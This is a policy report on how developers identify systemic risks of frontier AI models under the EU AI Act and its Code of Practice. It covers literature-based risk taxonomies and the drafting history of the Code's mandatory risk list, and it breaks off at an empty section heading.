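# Systemic risk identification for frontier AI models

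## What it means to identify a systemic risk

Systemic risk identification is the step in which the developer of an advanced AI model decides which large-scale dangers from that model to investigate. Such a model is general-purpose. It can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and many businesses may build it into their products. Nobody can test it for every possible harm, so the developer first has to settle on a list of risks. The developer's tests, safeguards and decision about whether to release the model all depend on that list.

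The most detailed public procedure for identifying systemic risks comes from the European Union. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them through its AI Office. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 gives developers a way to meet the requirement. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its Safety and Security Chapter, which this report calls "the Code", covers systemic risk.

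### The first of four steps

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a non-profit's online copy of the text, gives the full assessment process for companies that have signed. It has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks stemming from the model.
2. Analyse each identified risk.
3. Determine whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safety or security mitigations and start again from step 1.

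A signatory must complete this process at least once before it places the model on the EU market, and again when certain later changes require it to update its report to the AI Office. In between, it runs lighter tests at trigger points, such as a given amount of training, which it must describe and justify.

Almost everything after step 1 applies only to identified risks. One example is the risk that a popular chatbot worsens mental health across a population. Public mental health is among the examples that the Code's drafters told providers to draw on. If a provider identifies this as a systemic risk of its model, it must write scenarios of how the harm could occur, evaluate the model for it, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and set criteria for judging the risk acceptable. Normally it must also bring in independent evaluators. A provider that considers the same risk but does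 not identify it as systemic doesn't have to take any of these steps for it.

Two other requirements may catch risks that signatories miss at step 1. Signatories must track and report serious incidents, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not they foresaw the risk. Their evaluations must also include open-ended testing, which may reveal behaviour that nobody expected. But incident reports come after the harm, and the open-ended testing is part of evaluating risks already identified. A risk is easy to miss at step 1, and the omission may go unnoticed for a long time.

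Identifying fewer risk scenarios can also reduce the evaluation a signatory must do. A signatory may skip outside evaluation of a new model for a given risk if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. One condition is that, after identification, the signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the risk. A company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer new scenarios, which makes this condition easier to meet.

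### The definition in the AI Act

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Article 3(65) adds the conditions that make a risk systemic, and the official wording is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that a model can fall outside the definition merely because competitors have overtaken it, even though its users and dangers haven't changed. Lawyers also dispute whether a risk is "specific" only if frontier models alone pose it, or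 also if they make it markedly worse.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU's single market. This impact can arise from the models' reach. It can also arise from harm, whether it has already happened or is reasonably foreseeable, to any of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Because reasonably foreseeable effects count, a provider cannot wait for harm to happen before identifying the risk.

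The reference to the market is odd in a clause about health and rights. Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow reading that counts only economic effects, which has some support in the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. They prefer a broad reading, in which fundamental rights are part of what makes up the market, so serious damage to rights is damage to the market. They concede that the wording does not settle the matter. The broad reading seems better, because under the narrow one a mass violation of privacy or a corrupted election would qualify only through its commercial side effects, and the express mention of fundamental rights would add very little.

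Last, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. If a model gives distorted answers about job applicants, for instance, every recruitment tool built on it may repeat the distortion.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. (Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation but impose no duties of their own.) Under the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach. They also depend on factors such as its autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.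 The recital then lists concerns from international work on AI, among them weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. These examples cover much more than the four risks the Code makes compulsory for every signatory, and coverage of the rest depends heavily on what each provider chooses to identify.

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system fails. Hacker and colleagues quote a standard definition by Kaufman and Scott, "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The classic case is the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. Even a mid-sized bank can be systemically important if enough other institutions depend on it. In the Act, by contrast, the risk originates in the capabilities of one very advanced model, and no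 system has to collapse. Grave harm to public health can be enough if it can spread through products built on the model. The Act comes closest to the financial meaning in recital 110, which mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community. Hacker and colleagues think the Act's version is too narrow because it leaves out failures that emerge when many ordinary models interact or share a flaw. Their criticism of the term is fair, but the Act's duties fall on individual developers, who may be poorly placed to see how other companies' models behave together.

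### Which models, and which risks

Whether a model belongs to the Act's regulated class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" depends mainly on how much computation went into training it. Which systemic risks the model actually has is a separate question, though the Act's wording makes the two easy to confuse. The Code's identification procedure is for investigating the second question.

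A model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the total includes computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic data, but not for purely diagnostic testing. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, using a wider set of criteria.

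Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they usually know early whether a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing, which can be before training ends. A signatory then has four weeks to approve its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk, and must in any case approve it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

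A provider may contest the classification by arguing, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Guidelines do not allow a provider to contest the classification by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. Safeguards are instead considered at step 3, which determines whether a risk is acceptable.

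So a model can be in the class before anyone has identified any risk that it poses. Models outside the class can also cause serious and widespread harm. Hacker and colleagues point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of real individuals. The systemic-risk rules do not oblige the developers of such models to identify this harm.

Hacker and colleagues blame the Act's drafting for the confusion. On their reading, a model should be classified only if it has high-impact capabilities and also exhibits systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The Guidelines allow for this to a limited extent, since a provider may try to show that a highly capable model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. But the provider has to make that case, and the model stays in the class until the Commission accepts it.

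The threshold may also come to cover too many models. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Many of those models would be nowhere near the frontier, and their providers would be looking for risks "specific to" capabilities that their models lack. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and the chairs urged it to use the tools it has.

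### Who must comply, and what signing changes

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is located and whether or not it charges for the model. Offering access over the internet or a free download counts as placing a model on the market. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's transparency rules unless their model has systemic risk. In mid-2025, the chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

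Companies have the same obligations under the Act whether or not they sign the Code, but signing changes how they prove that they have met them. On 1 August 2025 the European Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of the relevant articles, as the civil-society project CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission undertook to focus on checking whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine in light of the commitments it has carried out. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the matters covered by that chapter.

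A provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance by "other adequate means". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. The provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. It can identify risks by another method, but it should expect to explain how that method compares with the Code's.

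Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, although Hacker and colleagues write that it does. Under such a presumption, the law would treat signatories as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. The Guidelines reserve it for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that are eventually to replace the Code. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms in its recitals that codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity.

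Those amendments otherwise left the rules described here largely unchanged. They added definitions of smaller companies and changed the Act's definition of a safety component, but not those of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to give a code general validity across the EU, but providers may still rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. The amendments granted extra time mostly for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments neither suspended nor deferred the existing obligations for general-purpose models.

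### Compile, classify, select

Step 1 of the Code's procedure has three operations. The provider first compiles a broad list of candidates, which are risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It starts from the five interests in the legal definition and draws on general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office and other official bodies. It then classifies the candidates by their nature, such as how quickly the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and by their sources, such as a capability of the model or the tools it can use. Finally, it selects the candidates it judges to be systemic risks of this particular model. The four compulsory risks go on the final list regardless, and the provider must then write scenarios for every risk on it.

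## Catalogues of AI risks built from the literature, 2022 to 2024

A provider compiling its first list of candidate risks can start from existing taxonomies. Before the Code existed, researchers had gathered the dangers that other authors attribute to AI and sorted them into categories.

In 2022 Steimers and Schneider classified sources of risk, rather than harms, into two groups: ethical aspects of a system, such as fairness and privacy, and features that affect its reliability, such as security and the complexity of its task (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, 2025). In 2023 McLean and colleagues reviewed 16 articles on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks, and drew six categories of risk from them (MIT AI Risk Repository, *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, 2024). Three far larger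 catalogues came out between August and November 2024, around the time work on the Code began.

### From search terms to categories

Researchers who build a taxonomy from the literature usually follow the steps of a systematic review. They fix their search terms and eligibility rules, search bibliographic databases and remove duplicates. Then they read titles and abstracts, drop irrelevant documents, and check the full text of the rest. They extract the passages that name a risk from each remaining document, give each passage a short label, and merge labels with similar meanings into categories.

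In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) applied this routine to the kind of risk the AI Act regulates. They adopted the Act's definition of systemic risk and asked how academic authors characterise such risks from AI. Their search terms came from the Act, including the examples in recital 110, and from a quick, unstructured reading of papers on large-scale harm, mainly eight of them. One of the eight was *Governing General Purpose AI*, in which the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung mapped unreliability, misuse and systemic risks.

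In May 2024 they tested two search strings. The first accepted any document that mentioned AI and contained both a word such as "systemic" or "catastrophic" and a word such as "risk" or "harm" anywhere in the searched text. The second required fixed phrases such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm". Three reviewers judged the titles of up to 200 results per database, newest first, so that the databases' undisclosed relevance rankings would not shape the sample. They found 13.4% of the first string's results relevant and 24.8% of the second's, and used the second.

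The full search covered Web of Science and Scopus, two large academic indexes, and MyHein, part of a legal database. It returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently read the title and abstract of each and settled disagreements by discussion. That left 112 documents to check thoroughly, of which they kept 86. They accepted reports, working papers and dissertations as well as journal articles, but excluded blogs, newspapers, speeches and anything not in English.

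*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* is based on a careful search, but the final steps took much less time. The paper describes them as a rapid review of the 86 documents, noting the risks and sources that each discussed, and promises a thorough coding in a later version. The public record lists only the submission of 24 November 2024, so the current figures of 13 risk categories and 50 sources are provisional.

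| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI that acts against human interests, through misalignment or loss of control |
| Democracy | Erosion of democratic processes and of trust in institutions |
| Discrimination | Inequality and bias on a large scale |
| Economy | Disrupted labour markets, financial instability, wider gaps in wealth |
| Environment | Pollution and effects on the climate |
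| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violation of rights and freedoms |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight |
| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals, and the creation of AI that can suffer |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people form beliefs |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships |
| Power | Concentration of military, economic or political power |
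| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races, geopolitical instability |
| Warfare | AI that amplifies the effects or failures of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

The categories are in alphabetical order to avoid ranking them. The list goes beyond recital 110 in some places, such as animals and the concentration of power, but it has no separate category for public health, the first interest that the Act names, or for major accidents. A chatbot that worsens mental health across a population would not clearly fit any category. The search phrases may partly explain these gaps, since doctors and safety engineers have little reason to describe their subject as "systemic risk" or "existential harm".

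The 50 sources vary widely. Some are model abilities, such as persuading people or modifying pathogens. Others are technical weaknesses, such as biased training data, or human habits, such as trusting a machine's output too readily. Many, such as races between developers, business models that depend on advertising, and totalitarian governments, have little to do with any particular model. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks seldom have a single source and tend to build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden accident.

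### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing taxonomies of AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. There were many, and they used terms inconsistently. "Privacy", for instance, might refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, included only documents that proposed a broad classification of AI risks, and excluded those that covered a single sector or kind of risk.

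Their search began in April 2024 in Scopus and seven preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. With later additions from reference lists, citations and experts, it produced 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers screened records with ASReview, a machine-learning tool. Each reviewer first labelled a random 1% of the search results. The software then put the records most likely to be relevant first and learned from each new label. The criteria for stopping included a run of 50 irrelevant records, and the reviewers left 9,343 records unscreened.

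A shortcut like this can miss relevant papers. The reviewers had four key papers they expected the software to find. When the other stopping conditions were met, it had found only three, because a fault had left the fourth several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different machine-learning model, which produced the missing paper within its first two records.

The database search found only 21 of the 43 documents in the Repository's first edition. The rest came from reference lists, later citations and experts' suggestions. The Repository now has 74 documents, and every one added since the first edition came from a recommendation. A catalogue that relies on keyword searches alone may therefore miss many relevant documents.

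Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks they had extracted using best-fit framework synthesis, which starts from an existing taxonomy. They coded a batch of risks with it, saw which ones didn't fit, revised the categories and repeated these steps until the categories were stable. They went through the whole process twice, because some of the documents classified risks by how they arise and others by the damage they do.

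The causal taxonomy grew out of one that Yampolskiy published in 2016, and it has three parts:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- Intent: whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether it occurs before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. If someone uses a chatbot to write fake news for political gain, the entity is human, the intent is intentional and the timing is post-deployment.

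The domain taxonomy is based on a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. Failures of system safety, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers did not fit well into its six areas, so the team expanded it to seven domains. These are discrimination and toxic content; privacy and security; misinformation; misuse by malicious actors; the ways people interact with AI; damage to society, the economy and the environment; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. They divide into 24 subdomains, such as "overreliance and unsafe use" and "power centralization".

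The Repository opened in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Version 4, released in December 2025, brought the number of frameworks to 74, and the version of the paper published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 reports 1,725 risks. Each of these is a category or subcategory as one framework presents it, so a risk that many frameworks mention is counted many times.

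Individual frameworks covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. The best argument for merging lists is that a company using one published framework as its checklist would probably miss most of the subdomains that other researchers had identified.

### A catalogue for the writers of standards

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), at the AI Standards Lab, wrote *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* so that people drafting standards and codes could copy its descriptions directly into their own documents. They put the catalogue in the public domain to make that easy. It covers data collection, training, evaluation, deployment, cybersecurity and the wider impacts of AI.

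The catalogue lists both sources of risk and measures for managing them, such as documenting how a developer collects and annotates its data. The two can overlap, because a weak safeguard may itself be a source of risk. For example, if benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, its score will be too high, and a developer who trusts the score may release a model that is less safe than it looks.

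Gipiškis and colleagues wanted engineers to use their October 2024 catalogue as a checklist, so that they would overlook fewer risks. They warn that it is not exhaustive and do not claim that its entries are equally likely or severe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* presents a more recent and much larger collection of safeguards, with more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks.

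### Separating causes from harms

Gipiškis and colleagues give the clearest definitions. They define a harm as a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment. A risk source is an element that, alone or in combination, could give rise to risk, so sources come earlier in the causal chain than harms. The distinction is useful because a developer may be able to remove a source but can usually only respond to a harm. The Code also treats the source of a risk separately from the public interest at stake.

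Uuk and colleagues list a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen more lethal as a source of risk, and the danger would go under "warfare". In the Repository, the cause would be a human acting intentionally after deployment, and the domain would be malicious use, in the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons. A coder could reasonably choose a different subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", because it explicitly includes weapons development.

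Gipiškis and colleagues identify this flaw in the Repository. They argue that some of its domains, such as "AI system safety, failures and limitations", can also be regarded as causes, and they propose separate taxonomies for harms and sources. The pathogen risk would then have a model capability as its source and "dangerous content" as its harm.

Their solution is also imperfect. The team's list of harms includes dangerous instructions, which don't meet its own definition of a harm because they have not yet damaged anyone. It also includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, which are ways of doing damage rather than damage itself. Uuk and colleagues have a similar problem with "governance", a category they describe partly as the difficulty of regulating a technology that changes so fast. Their list of sources also includes "rapid development outpacing regulation".

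Some of this confusion is probably unavoidable. Loss of trust in elections is itself a harm, and it can also lead to political violence. Whether an author calls it a cause or a harm depends on how far they trace its effects.

Other risks have no single cause to record. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish isolated failures from system failures, in which harm comes from how components interact. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a brief stock-market collapse caused partly by interactions among trading algorithms that were each working as intended. The Repository's causal taxonomy has no dedicated category for such cases. About 21% of the risks coded for entity fell under "other", which covers both interactions between humans and AI and vague descriptions.

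Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious best way to organise a long list of sources, and that completeness matters more than organisation. That seems right for a first list of candidates, because a risk in the wrong category is still on the list. Categories matter more when someone counts the risks in them, because one concern can be counted twice if categories overlap.

### What such a catalogue can establish

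Researchers still use these taxonomies as reference points. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) presents the categories of Uuk and colleagues alongside those of the Repository. MIT researchers have also mapped more than 1,000 AI governance documents to taxonomies, including one of risks (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

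An entry in a catalogue shows that somebody has raised a risk in writing. This makes the risk worth considering, but it is not evidence that the risk is real. Uuk and colleagues call their work purely descriptive and say that they document risks and sources "without evaluating the plausibility of any of these". Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or the interactions between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, likewise cautions that a risk's inclusion does not necessarily imply that it is likely or severe, or that it requires policy action.

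Frequencies in the Repository measure what authors have paid attention to and are not a ranking of the risks. System safety appears in more than three quarters of the Repository's frameworks, risks from interactions between several AI systems in 7%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. Among the coded risks, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues note that most frameworks concentrate on language models and neglect newer concerns such as AI agents, so a low count may mean only that a risk is new.

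A high count can also mislead, because taxonomies borrow from one another. If ten authors adapt the same influential list, its categories will appear ten times without any new evidence that the dangers exist. The large catalogues aren't fully independent either, because Uuk co-authored the Repository paper and Slattery co-authored the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker support than agreement between teams with no members in common.

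The choice of keywords also has a large effect. The pilot by Uuk and colleagues measured what share of the results was relevant, but it could not show how many relevant papers both search strings had missed. These could easily include an economist's paper on AI and redundancies that didn't use a phrase such as "societal impact". Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed important terms. "Systemic risk" is also awkward to search for because its meaning varies. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it covers harms from widespread deployment and is separate from misuse, so it would exclude an AI-assisted biological attack, whereas under the AI Act the same attack could be a central case.

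Different fields also classify AI risks differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has separate taxonomies for the literatures on AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics taxonomy includes misinformation and malicious use, while the safety taxonomy includes badly specified systems and systems that cannot adapt when their environment changes. A team that starts with one literature is likely to treat the other's concerns as leftovers. Something similar happened with the Repository, whose domain taxonomy began with Weidinger's categories. Failures of system safety were among the most common risks that did not fit. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework influences how people see risks. Their repeated revisions added the missing risks, though the original structure is still visible.

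Much of the underlying literature has not been peer-reviewed. Only 25 of the Repository's 74 documents are peer-reviewed articles; the others are 26 preprints, 15 reports and 8 conference papers. Uuk and colleagues also included many unreviewed documents to capture a broader range of views, accepting that this might reduce rigour. This was reasonable for a list of candidate risks, because a stricter rule would have excluded a good deal of recent work and peer review would not have supplied the missing estimates of likelihood.

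The Repository's totals for individual domains are approximate, because coding the risks also involves judgement. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would assign the same categories. A risk that fits several domains goes into the most relevant one, so one reader might class AI-generated disinformation as misinformation and another as malicious use.

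Several researchers who built the Repository later tried to estimate the likelihood and severity of AI risks. They asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 categories of risk, apparently the Repository's subdomains, over a five-year horizon. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeatedly and see anonymised feedback between rounds. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continued, with a catastrophe defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable.

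Even here, the ranking of risks depends on the question. The experts expected the most severe harms from five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, power centralization and sophisticated false information. When they assumed reasonable precautions, five risks remained above 10%. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* reports that environmental harm, along with inequality and unemployment, replaced competitive dynamics and false information among the five.

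These ratings are more useful for setting priorities than a count of publications, but they are still opinions. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reports that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI harms remain limited for the vast majority of risks. The experts therefore had little to check their estimates against. They were also rating a fixed set of categories taken from the literature.

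## How the EU drafts divided mandatory from optional risks, 2024 to 2025

Each risk on the EU Code's compulsory list would create work for companies, so the drafters had a harder choice than researchers compiling catalogues, who can include every risk anyone has raised because nobody has to act on the entries. The drafters published three versions between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. In that time the compulsory list shrank from six risks to four.

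### The first draft's six risks

Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and ten colleagues, the independent experts who chaired the drafting, released the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November 2024. Signatories would have to treat six types of risk as systemic:

- Cyber offence, such as discovering or exploiting software vulnerabilities.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, meaning help with developing, acquiring or using such weapons.
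- Loss of control over powerful autonomous models.
- Automated use of models for AI research, which could speed up development unpredictably.
- Persuasion and manipulation on a large scale, including disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media.
- Large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies.

Under the draft, a signatory "may" also identify further systemic risks, such as major accidents, mass surveillance or damage to the environment. The risks were therefore in two tiers from the start, and the second was entirely voluntary. The draft had no procedure for finding these further risks. Under its two-sentence measure on identification, signatories were to determine the systemic risks most relevant to their model, using the six and any others they chose to consider.

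The chairs also set out eight dimensions of a risk's "nature", meaning attributes that affect how someone could assess and mitigate it.

| Dimension | Examples in the first draft |
|---|---|
| Origin | Model capabilities, model distribution |
| Actor driving the risk | State, group, individual, autonomous AI agent, none |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional |
| Novelty | Precedented, unprecedented |
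| Probability and severity | Low impact but likely, high impact but unlikely, high expected impact |
| Velocity | Gradual, sudden, continuously changing |
| Visibility | Open, hidden |
| Course of events | Linear, feedback loop, compound, chain reaction |

These dimensions describe a risk but don't help anyone decide whether it is systemic. A government's secret disinformation campaign and a small fraud would both be intentional, precedented and hidden. The chairs published a compulsory list before settling the criteria for inclusion, and they acknowledged the gap in a box of open questions. They asked which criteria should define a systemic risk, which risks they should add first, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

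Participants had two weeks to respond and sent 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels group that works on human rights in technology policy, argued that the chairs had favoured severe dangers even when there was little evidence that they were likely. Bias in existing models was well documented, yet discrimination came last on the list. CDT Europe wanted the chairs to remove two qualifiers from that item: "large-scale", because it could lead providers to neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models. It also asked them to add child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and invasions of privacy to the list.

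CDT Europe also worried that some of the six risks were defined too broadly. Every political campaign tries to persuade people, and the science behind a vaccine can resemble the science behind a weapon. A developer guarding against a loosely defined risk might block lawful speech or research.

### The second draft's criteria

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, listed five compulsory risks. Automated AI research was now part of "loss of human oversight". The chairs narrowed manipulation to large-scale campaigns that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, and no longer mentioned loss of trust in the media. They kept large-scale illegal discrimination, for example through biased models in high-stakes automated decisions, but excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression from this category.

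This time the chairs disclosed how they had chosen. They started with the Act's definition and added four considerations about the nature of a risk: whether harm could happen fast, set off further harm, resist reversal, or reach a large scale through a few people or events. Three more were practical:

- Major international frameworks already recognised the risk.
- Providers could meaningfully assess it, or soon would be able to.
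- Someone had already shown how to assess at least part of it.

The three practical considerations favour familiar risks, because a serious risk that nobody yet knows how to test for would do badly on all of them. Favouring familiar risks is defensible in a compulsory list, since there is little point in requiring companies to do the impossible, but it does not help a company looking for risks that others have missed. The chairs still encouraged signatories to use the same considerations in their own searches. They dropped the practical ones from the next draft, explaining that these might change and could depend on each signatory's circumstances.

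Signatories now had to consider the second tier of risks, all of which a company could have ignored under the November draft. This tier covered risks to infrastructure and reliability, risks to fundamental rights, and any other large-scale harm to interests such as public health or the environment. The rights group included privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

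MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* questioned the difference between committing to "treat" a risk as systemic and committing to "consider" it. The second draft gave providers little guidance on what considering a risk involved, and left them to judge whether something endangered society as a whole. MediaLaws also thought the distinction was hard to reconcile with the importance the Act gives to fundamental rights.

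The AI Office raised a different concern in a box in the second draft. It suggested that the list of risks might belong in official guidelines, because "systemic risk" is a legal term that must mean the same for every provider, including those that never sign the voluntary Code. The concern was reasonable, but the list stayed in the Code.

### The third draft's shorter list

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described identification as "selecting and further characterising" systemic risks that were "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Four risks were mandatory: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chairs had restored the name "loss of control" because stakeholders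 found it clearer than "loss of human oversight".

The remaining risks moved to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". A signatory had to select a further risk if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, but the signatory judged both conditions itself and consulted the list only "as appropriate". These risks were therefore nearly optional. Critics called them optional, and the chairs described them as additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

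Under the second draft, a signatory had to define risk tiers for every risk it identified, including a tier it would consider unacceptable. The third draft required tiers only for the four mandatory risks. The chairs explained that tiers might not suit other risks, as stakeholders had pointed out.

The drafts had also changed how they used the concept of a risk's nature, from describing any risk to helping decide whether a risk belonged on the list. Of the original eight dimensions, only velocity and course of events clearly remained. The other considerations were now difficulty of reversal, asymmetric impact, significant impact and a link to advanced capabilities.

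| Risk | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final text, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| CBRN | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required, narrowed | Required, redefined | Required |
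| Automated AI research | Required | Dropped as a separate risk; part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Not a separate required risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Provider decides after a required process |
| Privacy | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Provider decides after a required process |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Must consider | Optional | Provider decides after a required process |
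| Major accidents | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Provider decides after a required process |

### When discrimination became optional

Commentators differ on which draft changed how discrimination was classified. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, say it was the second. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, say it was the third.

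The drafts support the later date. The second draft includes large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic, and MediaLaws read the draft the same way at the time. The third draft lists discrimination only on the secondary list, as a risk to non-discrimination, so it became optional on 11 March 2025. The confusion may have arisen because the second draft put other fundamental-rights risks in its lower tier, along with harm from "model malfunction or bias".

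### The case for a short list

The chairs explained in notes to the third draft that they had limited the list to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, as the Act's definition requires. They thought some of the risks they had removed were serious but better handled by the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the EU's two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

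The text firmly supports this argument. If a model's wide reach were enough to make its risks systemic, the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would add very little. In practice, a company can also reject job applicants unfairly using a much older model, so special duties for a few frontier developers would leave most such discrimination untouched. Rules on recruitment software can address it wherever it occurs.

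The chairs also said they did not want to lock in "an inappropriately small set" of risks or methods while so much was uncertain. They had written the rest of the draft to accommodate more risks later. In their July 2025 statement, hosted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they still favoured the narrow reading and suggested that the European Commission state, as an enforcement priority, that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

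### The case for compulsory rights risks

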